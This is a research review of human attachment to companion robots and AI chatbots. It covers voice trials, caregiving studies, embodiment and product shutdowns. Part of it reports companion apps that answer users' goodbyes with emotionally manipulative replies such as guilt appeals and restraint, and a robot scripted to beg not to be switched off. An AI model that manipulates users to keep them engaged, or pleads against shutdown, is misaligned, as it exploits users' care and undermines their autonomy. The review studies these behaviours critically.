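| Voice at low and at high use | The researchers chose voice or text; participants chose how long to talk | Better when brief and worse when prolonged, in the March account only |

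Only the first two comparisons can show cause and effect on their own. Voices were assigned at random, so the groups should have been alike in every other way. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the first five minutes. Heavy use might have made people lonelier, lonely people may well have talked longer, or something else, such as a breakup, might have caused both. The last comparison starts from a random assignment, but people who talked to a voice for an hour a day may have differed from people who typed for an hour a day, so it doesn't show that longer sessions with a voice do harm.

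Voice could still make a difference, even though the trial found no significant effect. Five minutes a day with a general assistant is light use compared with what some Replika users choose, and a small effect could be hard to detect with about 330 people in each of the three groups. Because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, the results also can't show whether using a chatbot at all made people more or less lonely. None of the four outcomes is attachment in the strict sense, and a person could become attached to a voice without becoming lonelier or losing control over their use of the chatbot.

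On average, messages in the text conversations contained more signs of emotion than those in the voice conversations, which goes against the assumption that speech is more intimate than text. Perhaps people are more willing to type something painful than to say it aloud where a flatmate might hear.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) also describes OpenAI's research on how people used ChatGPT outside the trial. Automated classifiers searched nearly 40 million interactions for signs of emotional engagement and found none in the vast majority. The researchers also studied heavy users of the voice mode, the thousand people who sent it the most messages on a given day. A small group of them had emotional conversations much of the time, and these users were significantly more likely to agree that they considered ChatGPT a friend.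 They had chosen to use the voice mode and to use it heavily, so their answers can't show that the voice led them to see ChatGPT as a friend.

What people talked about may matter more than whether they spoke or typed. Shi and colleagues analysed the same 28-day trial to see whether participants would choose an AI or a human to talk to about personal issues. Preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. Because the researchers assigned topics at random, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the link between heavy use and loneliness. That advantage doesn't apply to people in the open-ended group who chose to discuss personal matters. The researchers also didn't ask whether participants would have minded a different chatbot.

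## Does a machine that needs care hold people more strongly?

Machines can give people attention, but many also seem to want something back, as LOVOT does when it asks for hugs. People can bond with someone they look after as well as with someone who looks after them.

Psychologists attribute this to the caregiving system, which moves people to protect and comfort someone who seems distressed or vulnerable. People seeking comfort stop once they feel safe, but a parent keeps comforting a child until the child seems better. Someone comforting a chatbot therefore depends on the chatbot, and on the company that runs it, to signal when they have done enough.

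A robot's needs are partly real, since its owner has to charge and repair it. A chatbot's user has no such work to do, so the chatbot's needs exist almost entirely in what it says. Its memory may be an exception, since a company can delete it. Some users interviewed by Manoli and colleagues felt obliged to safeguard their companion's memories.

### Robots that need help

In *Caregiving role in human-robot interaction* (2013), Kim, Park and Sundar compared giving care to a robot with receiving care from it. Sixty college students met Nao, a small humanoid robot. According to Penn State's *Robot mom would beat robot butler in popularity contest*, the robot either examined the student's eyes like a concerned doctor or needed the student's help to calibrate its own. Students who received care saw the robot more positively than students who gave it. They also trusted the robot more and were more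 satisfied with the relationship, apparently because they thought they got more out of it.

This result goes against the idea that need strengthens a bond. But helping a robot calibrate its eyes is closer to maintenance than to comforting someone, and a robot playing a doctor has more chances to seem clever.

In *Tell Me More*, Martelaro, Nneji and colleagues (2016) had 61 high-school students spend about 14 minutes building an electronic circuit with a robot tutor that was equally useful to all of them. The robot admitted weaknesses to some students, such as "Sometimes I get lonely", and told the others facts about its hardware. Students who heard the admissions rated the robot higher on average for companionship (5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.9) and trust (6.1, compared with 5.4). Both differences are around 0.6 standard deviations.

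The companionship score averages ratings of how "cuddly", "kind" or "warm" the robot was, so it describes the robot's character more than people's attachment to it. The trust result is less reliable. The original ten questions showed no significant effect, and the researchers then kept only three because students had given the robot nearly top marks on the other seven. That reason is sensible, but choosing questions after seeing the answers makes a chance finding more likely.

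Sixteen students told the vulnerable robot something personal and emotional, compared with nine who told the other robot, although they did not rate themselves as disclosing more. Some reassured the vulnerable robot, while others answered curtly, perhaps because it felt awkward to hear a robot they had just met confess that it was lonely. The two experiments are compatible if people warm to a robot that admits weakness while it helps them, but not to one that only needs help.

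### A robot that asks to stay on

Bartneck's talking robot begged every participant not to switch it off, so his experiment could not isolate the effect of the begging. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, varied whether the robot begged. Eighty-five people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. With 43 of them, the robot cried "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared of staying in the dark.

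Thirteen of those 43 people left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea. The researchers asked all 14 for their reasons, and some gave more than one:

| Reason for leaving the robot on | People |
|---|---|
| Felt sorry for the robot | 8 |
| Did not want to act against its will | 6 |
| Had a free choice | 3 |
| Wondered whether it would go on interacting | 2 |
| Afraid of doing something wrong | 2 |
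| Surprised by its behaviour | 1 |

If the plea engaged the caregiving system, we would expect people to feel sorry for the robot. Respecting its will is closer to good manners or a moral rule.

A bond with the robot does not seem to explain the result. Horstmann and colleagues also varied the robot's earlier behavior, so that it told some people jokes and talked about its birthday but kept to the task with others. People liked the friendly robot more, but they were not significantly more likely to leave it on. Among those who switched it off despite its plea, people who had met the friendly robot hesitated for 6.2 seconds on average, and those who had met the businesslike one hesitated for 14.4. The researchers suggest that a sudden show of fear was harder to make sense of in a robot that had seemed to be a mere machine. People who liked the robot more did feel more stress afterwards, so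 liking it may have affected how they felt about the decision without changing what they did.

A plea can evidently move people who have no particular attachment to a machine. Ten minutes is too short to find out whether it would have a stronger effect on someone who has owned the machine for several years.

### Chatbots that need comfort

*Caring for Vincent* (Lee, Ackermans and colleagues, 2019) is the closest chatbot equivalent of Kim's experiment. In the study, 67 people exchanged messages with a chatbot called Vincent for two weeks. One version of Vincent led people through exercises in being kinder to themselves. The other confessed to embarrassing mistakes, such as not paying its server bill, and asked for advice. Afterwards, people identified slightly more with the Vincent that needed care (3.5 out of 7, compared with 3.1), but the difference was not significant. With only about 32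 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

Some participants in each group grew fond of Vincent. One who had the needy version "really missed" it when it started a conversation late, and one who had the helpful version asked, "can I keep him?" Another participant complained that "you can't go making people worried about a freaking chatbot" after the needy version joked about tidying up its server and then did not reply.

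De Freitas argues that companion apps make leaving hard because a user who logs off gives up a source of comfort. If the companion also seems distressed, the user has to abandon someone in apparent need. He calls this the capture of the caregiving system, and points out that companies have a reason to encourage it because they earn more when people stay. He also suggests that users who care for an app may have less care to give other people. An app could then displace friendships even if it did little to satisfy the user's own wish for company.

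De Freitas overstates the case when he describes this as unique to AI companions, since his own comparison lists pets and people as eliciting care too. A LOVOT also elicits care, without speaking. A companion app differs mainly in that it can say it is hurt when someone tries to leave.

Some users describe feeling bound to a companion that seems to need them. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), participants said they felt obliged to look after their companions, and one woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion apps, quotes someone who felt guilty about pursuing a classmate because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, "even though I knew it was not real". But in another account from the same study, a user praises a chatbot for never asking for anything in return,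 so some people may value a companion because it has no needs.

### What companion apps say when people leave

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. In each of 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They coded 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps as emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, the wellness companion Flourish, sent no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently do without them.

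These figures describe what a newcomer would see after a very short conversation. They don't show how often regular users see such messages, and many never say goodbye. In the three sets of real conversations the researchers examined, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one. It is also unclear whether the companies intended the messages. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend might object to a goodbye even if nobody designed it to keep users online.

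In an experiment to measure the effect, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4 for the study. Each person then sent a goodbye message, received one of six replies at random, and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Example from the experiment | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
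|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint at something the user will miss | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complaint about leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
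| Appeal to the companion's need | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3.2% | – | – |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting significantly longer than the neutral one. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports an increase of up to 14-fold, which is so large partly because people who got the neutral reply sent almost nothing. The most effective reply added between three and four short messages.

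The appeal to need, the most direct test of De Freitas's argument, had the smallest effect, keeping people only 26 seconds longer than the neutral reply. It was also fairly rare. In the five apps that used manipulative replies, it made up about a fifth of those replies, or roughly 8% of all replies to a goodbye.

### Guilt, curiosity or annoyance?

People also rated how they felt when they read Jessie's reply, and De Freitas and colleagues used mediation analysis to see which feelings accounted for the extra conversation. Neither guilt nor enjoyment accounted for any of it. Curiosity helped explain why the hint worked so well, since people had to stay to find out what Jessie wanted to say. Angrier people sent more messages and wrote more words after every manipulative reply, but did not stay longer, perhaps because they sent a quick retort and left.

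Politeness may matter as much as any of these feelings, though the questionnaire did not cover it. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, 50 for each manipulative reply. People answered politely in 42.8% of them and repeated that they wanted to go in 75.4%. After the appeal to need, 54.2% were polite and 20.8% pushed back. One person told a pleading Jessie, "You have been more than enough". Another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

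The kinder answers could have come from care or from politeness, and it is hard to tell which. The guilt questions covered remorse and wanting to apologise, but people can comfort someone without feeling either, so the absence of guilt doesn't rule out caregiving. The researchers also expected little guilt from people who had known Jessie for 15 minutes, because guilt usually arises in close relationships. The experiment shows that manipulative farewells work on near-strangers, mostly for reasons unrelated to a bond, but it is weak evidence about someone who has talked to the same companion every night for two years.

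For the same reason, a longer conversation is a poor sign of a stronger bond. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. It made people more curious, but no more likely to think they would enjoy continuing. A better measure would be whether people come back the next day, which none of these experiments recorded.

Appeals to need might even make people less likely to return. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a single exchange from an invented app and asked whether they would consider giving up the app. Their willingness to do so averaged 70 out of 100 after the appeal to need and 46 after a neutral farewell. The hint made no significant difference, although it had kept people in conversation the longest. But these people had no companion of their own to lose, and someone who did might be touched by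 the same plea.

### Predictions still to test

De Freitas makes two predictions that would test his argument more directly. Both remain untested:

1. If researchers make users more attached to a companion, for instance through personalisation or repeated conversations, its displays of distress should become better at keeping them.
2. Feeling responsible for a companion, or guilty about leaving it, should help explain any link between using it and replacing human company with it. This should hold even after researchers account for how much comfort users seek from it.

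The comparison of five and fifteen minutes does not test the first prediction, because it used a hint rather than distress and ten more minutes are unlikely to make anyone attached. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning new users a companion that remembers them or one that does not, and after several weeks varying how the companion responds to a goodbye. De Freitas's account implies that distress should add more time for users whose companion remembers them, if memory has made them more attached. If distress adds the same amount of time for both groups, politeness would explain the result just as well.

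The second prediction is harder to test because people who see less of their friends may turn to a companion and then feel responsible for it. A single survey could not separate this from De Freitas's explanation. Researchers would have to follow the same users over time, and preferably assign some at random to a companion that never expresses needs.

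## How much does a physical body add?

A companion app can have a name, reply attentively, remember its users and plead with them to stay, but it can't be physically present with them. If a robot's body accounts for much of people's attachment to it, studies of robots will overstate how strongly people bond with language agents. The most direct way to find out is to run the same language model in a robot and in a chatbot and compare how people respond. A few researchers have done this, though mostly with small groups.

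### Having a body and being in the room

Li's 2015 survey, *The benefit of being physically present*, separates the effect of having a body from the effect of being in the room, which most studies combine. A robot on video has a body but is not in the room. The survey covers 33 experiments comparing robots in the room, robots on a screen and animated characters. Robots in the room were more persuasive and made a better impression than animated characters or the same robots on video. People also performed better with a robot in the room than with one on video. But people responded in much the same way to robots and animated characters when both were on a screen. Li concludes that physical presence matters, but that having a body does not matter by itself.

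If this is right, an app with an animated figure should affect people about as much as a robot on a video call. The findings from caregivers who talked to Pepper over video would then apply reasonably well to such an app, but poorly to a Pepper in the living room. However, Li compared only the direction of the effects, not their size, so we can't use the survey to estimate how much being in the room adds. The survey also covers persuasion, impressions and performance, but not bonds.

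A larger review, *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, 2019), reached a similar conclusion after examining 65 studies published between 2003 and 2017. The results entirely favoured the physical robot in 63.1% of the studies and went mostly or entirely against it in only 6.1%. In one experiment, for example, people were more likely to obey an odd request to throw books in the bin when it came from a robot in the room than from a screen.

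Most of these studies were short, so they probably overstate the benefit of a body. Deng and colleagues suggest that a robot's body matters most for first impressions and less as people learn what the robot can do. They also expect the benefit to depend on the task. A body should help a home companion, which has to maintain a relationship, but an agent without one should be good enough when people only need to reveal personal information.

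People may also feel sorrier for a robot that is physically there. *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (Darwesh, Singh and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2015 experiment by Seo and colleagues, which compared people's empathy for a physical robot and a simulated one, as evidence that the physical robot may receive more. If so, the experiment in which a Nao robot begged not to be switched off may overstate how many people would give in to a chatbot. But this comparison cannot separate Li's two explanations, because a simulated robot has no body and is not in the room.

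### The same language model in a robot and a chatbot

*Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2025) compared a robot with a chatbot over two weeks in the homes of 26 university students. The students did daily exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. Fourteen used Blossom, a small robot with a grey crocheted cover, and 12 used a chatbot. Both ran OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

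Four trained students then read the transcripts and judged whether each reply was highly intimate, meaning it revealed personal opinions, judgements or emotions. On the first day, 27% of replies to the robot were highly intimate, compared with 20% of replies to the chatbot. On the last day, the figures were 42% and 12%. The two trends differed significantly (p = 0.01). The share of replies showing active engagement with the exercises also rose with the robot, from 84% to 90%, and fell with the chatbot, from 79% to 69%. The two groups did not differ significantly in how readily they disclosed plain facts about themselves.

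These results are hard to explain by novelty, which should have made students most forthcoming at the start. Memory can't explain them either, since neither machine kept anything between sessions, although some students believed otherwise. The results also conflict with the suggestion by Deng and colleagues that people don't need a body in front of them to reveal personal information, even though Matarić worked on both papers.

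But the chatbot also lacked Blossom's voice and movement. Students in both groups typed their answers, but the robot read every reply aloud before it appeared on the screen, while the chatbot's replies appeared only as text. The robot also moved its head slowly up and down, as if breathing, to help the student relax. The extra disclosure could therefore have come from the body, the voice or the movement. In the 28-day ChatGPT trial by OpenAI and MIT, voice had no significant effect on loneliness or dependence, but those are different outcomes from disclosure. A chatbot that read its replies aloud in Blossom's voice would have been a better comparison.

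### Did students choose to keep using the robot?

A related paper, *LLM-powered socially assistive robot-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2026), gives more detail on what students did when they had a choice. Of its 38 students, 14 used the robot, 12 used the chatbot and 12 used ordinary worksheets on a web page. The group sizes, schedule and payment match those of the disclosure study, so the 26 students in that study are very probably the robot and chatbot groups from this one, and the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

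The exercises were compulsory for the first eight days and optional for the next seven.

| Outcome | Robot | Chatbot | Worksheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| General distress at the start (higher is worse) | 67.4 | 53.5 | 64.1 |
| Change in distress by day 15 | Fell by 8.8 | No significant change | Fell by 17.8 |
| Compulsory days on which anxiety fell significantly during the session | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
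| Average days of voluntary use in the second week | 2.07 | 3.67 | 1.08 |

Once students were free to stop, they used the chatbot more than the robot, if anything. The difference between the three groups was not significant (p = 0.1), but with so few students the study could easily have missed a real one. If the robot had created a stronger bond, we might expect students to have used it more. They spoke more warmly of the robot, though. One said, "It is like a friend or a pet", while a chatbot user said, "There is nobody there. It's just a bot." It seems people can be fond of a machine without using it more. A chatbot on a laptop is also easier to use in a spare moment than a robot that has to be switched on, so voluntary use may partly measure convenience.

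The improvements in mental health are not good evidence that a body helps either. Distress fell most among the students who used worksheets and had no agent. The chatbot group had the least distress to begin with and so had less room to improve. Its members were also much less anxious than the robot group before their first session, and Kian and colleagues report average anxiety scores of 46.8 and 66.4. This might explain why the robot's sessions reduced anxiety on more days than the chatbot's. The robot and the chatbot helped about equally in a further analysis that adjusted for how anxious students were beforehand. Compared with the worksheet, anxiety after a session was 6.3 points lower with the robot and 6.7 points lower with the chatbot.

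The same imbalance makes the disclosure result less convincing. Anxious people have more worries to tell a machine about, and the study ran during the last two weeks of the semester, when those worries were probably growing. The "last day" may also have differed between students. If it meant the last day a student used the machine, it could have fallen a week later for a keen user than for one who stopped as soon as the exercises became optional. Chatbot users who carried on longer may have run out of things to confide, and some of them said they had run out of topics.

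The body may still have made a difference. The gap between a rise from 27% to 42% and a fall from 20% to 12% is large, and the study is worth repeating with more students, equally anxious groups, a chatbot that speaks and a newer model. The choice of model may matter because students in both groups complained that GPT-3.5 gave generic advice, and a crocheted robot may add more to a dull conversation than to a good one.

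### When both machines can speak

In a study by Darwesh and colleagues, participants read about Katie Banks, a fictional young woman in financial trouble, and then had a short conversation about her with either the robot Pepper or a talking chatbot on a laptop. Both ran GPT-4o, with instructions to sound either empathetic or neutral. Participants then said how many hours they would volunteer to stuff envelopes for Katie's fundraiser.

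The average time volunteered was 3.4 hours after talking to the empathetic robot, 4.0 after the neutral robot, 4.6 after the empathetic chatbot and 3.0 after the neutral chatbot, and these differences were not significant. Volunteering for Katie measures sympathy for a third person and is little evidence of a bond with the machine. But participants also rated the machine itself, and those ratings did not differ significantly for likeability, trust, sociability or social presence. The social presence result is the most surprising, since a robot with a head and arms ought to feel more like company than a laptop does.

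This result and the students' disclosures do not show that Blossom's voice made the students disclose more. On the first day, the students with Blossom were only slightly more forthcoming than those with the chatbot, and most of the difference appeared later. One short conversation about a stranger could not have revealed an effect that takes two weeks to develop.

The size of the study is also unclear. Darwesh and colleagues report 60 participants, 15 in each of four groups, but they give their main test as F(3, 26). The second number should be the number of participants minus the number of groups, which implies 30 people. This may be only a misprint, since for one of the ratings they give an F of 1.59 and a p-value of 0.203, which fits 60 people better than 30 (with 30, the p-value would be about 0.216). Even 60 is a small number for detecting a modest difference, as they acknowledge.

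### Does a body change what people confide?

People may talk about much the same things whatever they are talking to. In *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics*, Chiang, Laban and colleagues (2025) reanalysed three laboratory experiments with 26, 27 and 61 participants. Each participant answered personal questions from a human, a humanoid Nao robot and a Google Nest Mini smart speaker. In all three experiments, a hidden operator made the robot and the speaker ask scripted questions, so the two differed in body but not in conversational skill.

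The researchers used software to group the answers by theme, and no theme came up significantly more often with one listener than another. In the largest experiment, for instance, 33% of the answers about balancing study and social life went to the human, 34% to the robot and 33% to the speaker.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the experimenters chose the questions. Someone who has just been asked about student finances will probably talk about money, whoever is asking. The analysis also looked at the subject of each answer, not its intimacy, so it does not contradict the finding that students became more open about their feelings with Blossom. Chiang and colleagues note that the listener did affect how people spoke. In the original experiments, people raised their pitch for the childlike Nao and spoke more clearly to the smart speaker. In single sessions, people tend to tell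 both robots and bodiless agents less than they tell another person.

Mutlu (2020), in *The virtual and the physical*, argues that a body changes the kind of response people have and not only its strength, so it is a mistake to ask how much a body adds. The argument starts from two experiments on eye contact. People who are talking look away from each other at fairly predictable moments, and researchers programmed an animated character and a robot to do the same. Well-timed glances away led people to disclose more to the character but not to the robot, and made the robot but not the character seem more thoughtful.

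Mutlu's explanation is that people treat a character on a screen as part of a scripted play in which they have been given a role. They treat a robot more like an unfamiliar animal, and want to know what it is and what it might do. If so, researchers could not predict how people respond to a language agent by assuming a slightly weaker version of their response to a robot. A cue that changes how people respond to one might have no effect on how they respond to the other.

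However, these were two separate experiments, and a significant result in one and a non-significant result in the other do not show that the character and the robot differed. Mutlu acknowledges that errors in sampling or measurement might explain the pattern. The theatre comparison also seems to fit a video game better than a companion app, whose user can steer the conversation anywhere. The hypothesis is interesting, but testing it further would require a single experiment with both the character and the robot.

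### Loneliness in older people

Older people are among the main intended users of companion robots. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of older people without dementia who used talking robots, voice assistants, chatbots or animated characters. The researchers could combine the loneliness results from ten of these studies.

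| Type of agent | Studies | Average reduction in loneliness (standardised) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 4 | 0.479 | 0.023 to 0.935 |
| Agents without a physical body | 6 | 0.274 | 0.174 to 0.374 |

Robots had a larger estimated benefit than voice assistants, but the estimate is so uncertain that its interval contains the entire interval for voice assistants. The true benefit of a robot could be nearly zero or more than three times that of a voice assistant. Satake and colleagues call the comparison exploratory and advise caution because there were so few robot studies.

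More studies of the same kind would not solve two other problems. First, all the figures compare people before and after they had the agent, with no comparison group, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. A researcher who visits a lonely person's home to install a robot may also provide some company, perhaps more than one who sets up a smart speaker. Second, no one randomly assigned people to a robot or a bodiless agent, and the studies differed in their devices, participants and length.

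The figures are weak evidence about language agents. Only one of the 17 studies used a large language model, and the calculation excludes it because it did not report the necessary averages. Most of the bodiless agents were therefore much worse at conversation than a current companion app. If the robots really did do better, part of the reason may be that a body matters more when a machine converses poorly.

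### Giving an AI companion a visible body

People who already have an AI companion can say what they expect a body would change. For *If I Can See You*, Chen, Zhan and Jin (2026) recruited 17 companion users from Reddit. Twelve described their companion as a close friend and five as a romantic partner. For three weeks, participants kept a diary of moments when they might want the companion with them, imagining that special glasses could make it appear in their surroundings. The researchers then edited the companion into participants' photographs and interviewed them about the edited images.

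Nearly all of them expected to feel more accompanied. One said that a companion occupying space would seem "more like an actual entity", and another liked the idea that it could witness an event with him. The body did not have to be human, and one woman wanted a blue ball of flames that pulsed as it talked.

But several thought that a body would also take something away. One man said that having only a voice let him imagine the companion's looks and personality, which made the experience more personal, and that a fixed appearance would limit him. Another worried that too much of a body might "break the fantasies". Robots don't offer this freedom to imagine, so some people may bond more strongly with a language agent than with a robot.

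Participants also did not want a visible companion distracting them while they cooked or drove. One woman who was happy to text her companion from the bath did not want it standing in the bathroom, and said she would be frightened if it approached silently. Chen and colleagues conclude that a body could deepen emotional dependence by making the companion feel more present and intimate.

These are predictions from people who had never lived with such a companion, and people are often wrong about what they will get used to. The body they imagined was also virtual. It would only appear to be in the room, and Li's survey does not show whether that is enough. Mutlu cites research suggesting that it might be, because people who meet a virtual character through such technology respond to it much as they would to a physical one. But people could not touch the companion itself. One participant hoped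 that touching a table or cup could count as touching it, while another rejected having to "pretend my cup is her hand".

### What touch might add

Touch may be the only thing a robot can offer that a language agent never can. It is also the only thing Khan and Blagrove expect to make robots and language agents differ in how they regulate a person's body.

This prediction draws on experiments on rats and mice, which found that a mother steadies her infant's heart rate, temperature and metabolism through separate senses. Losing her therefore removes several kinds of regulation at once. If these kinds are separate, a partner could supply some without the others. The table lists the main kinds of regulation Khan and Blagrove describe.

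| Effect of a partner | How a researcher could detect it | Does it depend on touch? |
|---|---|---|
| Calming someone under stress | A smaller rise in cortisol, or a faster recovery | No |
| Falling into step | Movements, gaze, speech or heartbeats that become coordinated | No |
| Distress when the partner is gone | Searching, protest or grief | No |
| Easing pain or fear | Lower pain ratings or a higher pain threshold | Partly, since holding hands and slow stroking help |
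| Steadying temperature and heart rate at rest | A gradual drift after the partner leaves | Yes |

The prediction is useful because it could easily be wrong. In Li's survey, people responded differently to a robot in the room even when it only talked or gestured, which is one reason to doubt the prediction. But the survey was about persuasion and impressions, and a robot might be more persuasive than an app without being better at lowering someone's cortisol. The second row of the table is a more serious difficulty. A robot that nobody touches can still nod, turn its head and breathe in time with someone, as Blossom was meant to. A voice app can only match the rhythm of a person's speech, and a text chatbot can hardly do even that.

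Nobody has tested the prediction. The LOVOT experiments can't test it because no group sat with the robot without touching it. Khan and Blagrove think few current robots are suitable for studying the steadying of temperature and heart rate, the effect that most clearly depends on touch. Pain is more practical to study first because researchers have already measured how a robot's touch affects it.

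To run the test, researchers could give people the same language model, with the same voice and memory of them, for several weeks. Some would have it as an app, some in a soft robot behind glass, and some in the same robot on their lap. The researchers would then apply mild, harmless heat to each person's arm and record how much it hurt and how their body responded. If Khan and Blagrove are right, the app and the robot behind glass should calm people equally, and only the robot on the lap should reduce pain more. If the robot behind glass did better than the app, the robot's presence in the room would matter even without touch, and results from robots would overstate how much comfort an app can give.

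## What happens when the machine is changed or taken away?

When a maker stops supporting a robot, the owner still has the body, which someone may be able to repair, while users of a companion app have nothing to repair. People have grieved over both kinds of loss, but some of their distress may be the upset people feel when anything they paid for stops working.

### Robots that outlasted their makers' support

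Sony launched its robot dog AIBO in 1999 and ran a "clinic" for broken ones. According to *Japan's Robots*, an article on Nippon.com, Sony had to suspend the service because spare parts had run out by 2014. Norimatsu Nobuyuki, a former Sony employee, had a company, A-Fun, that repaired old Sony products, and AIBO owners from all over Japan flooded it with requests.

A-Fun also arranged funerals. In 2018, a Buddhist priest chanted a sutra for 114 AIBOs, each with a tag showing which family it had belonged to. The Jakarta Post (2018) reported that the company had held funerals for about 800 of the robots. CGTN's *Robot dogs mourned at funeral in Japan* quotes a letter from an owner who wrote, "Tears rose in my eyes when I decided to say goodbye," and asked that the robot "help other AIBOs", presumably as a source of parts.

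Paying for repairs is better evidence of a bond than tears, because it costs the owner money. But Sony no longer made these models, so someone who just wanted a working AIBO also had reason to repair the old one. The funerals are ambiguous too, because the priest said that "All things have a bit of soul", and on that view even a machine nobody loved might deserve a prayer.

Jibo, a talking robot for the home, depended on its maker's servers. When the business collapsed, the company had the robot tell owners about the shutdown. Tom's Guide's *This Is Where We Are with Robots* quotes a line from its speech, "I've really enjoyed our time together". The Taipei Times (2019) describes an owner named White, who had been thinking of moving Jibo to the guest bedroom, partly because it interrupted her conference calls. "My heart broke," she said when she heard about the shutdown, and she compared Jibo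 to an annoying dog that you realise you loved all along.

White may have been fond of the robot without noticing. But the farewell speech may have produced some of the feeling, since a robot's plea can move people who have known it for only ten minutes.

Zeus News' *My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart* describes how the buyer of Jibo's assets kept the servers running for months without updates or bug fixes, until they began to malfunction. Owners of such robots have to expect this kind of decline. IEEE Spectrum's *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri* counts Jibo among three leading home-robot ventures that failed within about a year.

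When Embodied, which made a foot-high children's robot called Moxie, closed, videos showed children sobbing and begging someone to save their friend. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025, *I don't Want You to Die*) found 11 videos about the shutdown on social media. They showed four, chosen because the children were distressed, to 72 American adults and asked who was responsible. Participants most often named the company, but many also named parents, and they split almost evenly over whether the service should have to continue.

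Yang and colleagues did not study the affected families, so we don't know how many children grieved or for how long. A project called OpenMoxie let families keep some basic functions by running the software themselves, but this took significant programming skill. A family that can't program gets little use from the body of a robot that needs a server.

### Mourning a machine one hardly knows

People readily talk about a machine as if it had died. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm seemed to take an interest in their work. Each student then pressed a button to turn the arm off. For half the students, all the motors cut out at once, while for the other half, the arm first folded slowly inwards.

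Seventeen of the 20 students who saw the robot arm's motors cut out used negative terms such as "dying" or "lifeless", compared with three of the 20 who saw the arm fold up. Two minutes with a robot arm is too short to form a lasting bond, so people can use this kind of language without one.

Carter, Reig and colleagues (2020), in *Death of a Robot*, found something similar on Twitter. They removed identifying details from reactions to the loss of people, animals, robots and other objects, and asked participants to guess what each was about. Participants guessed that most were about humans. The robots included Opportunity, a Mars rover that almost none of its mourners can have seen in person. Most tweets about it used "you", "he" or "she", although people used "R.I.P" almost only for humans and animals.

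Sad posts about a chatbot are therefore weak evidence of a bond unless the writers also had a relationship with it to lose.

### Companions that changed overnight

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's maker, Luka, responded by removing erotic roleplay, a paid feature, for users everywhere, and companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject".

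Roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion, and many felt rejected after the app was updated (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*). Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka, the company that makes Replika, let users who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

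The companion app Soulmate shut down. In *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), Jaime Banks asked 58 of its users open-ended questions in the days before and after the shutdown. Most described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death, but most also coped by saving their companion's personality to recreate it on another service. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) explains that users who saw their companion as portable could try to move it, while those who thought it belonged to the app grieved an irrevocable death.

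People who recreated their companion elsewhere can't have been attached to one particular piece of software, though they may still have been attached to a specific character they shared a past with.

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. One student told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, but retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that some users were trying to preserve it by setting up models on their own computers and training them on its answers. AIBO owners also tried to preserve their machines, but a repaired AIBO is still the original, whereas these models are at best good imitations.

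| Machine | What happened | What the person still had | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBO | Sony ended repairs | A robot that worked until it broke | Repair by another company |
| Jibo | The maker collapsed and the servers began to fail | A robot with fewer and fewer functions | None without working servers |
| Moxie | The maker closed | A robot that needed new software | OpenMoxie, for people who could program |
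| Replika | Luka removed erotic roleplay | The same companion with a different manner | Luka restored the feature to earlier users after seven weeks |
| Soulmate | The app closed | Whatever the user had saved | Recreating the character elsewhere |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI replaced it and later retired it | ChatGPT with other models | OpenAI restored it in 2025, but users could only imitate it after the retirement |

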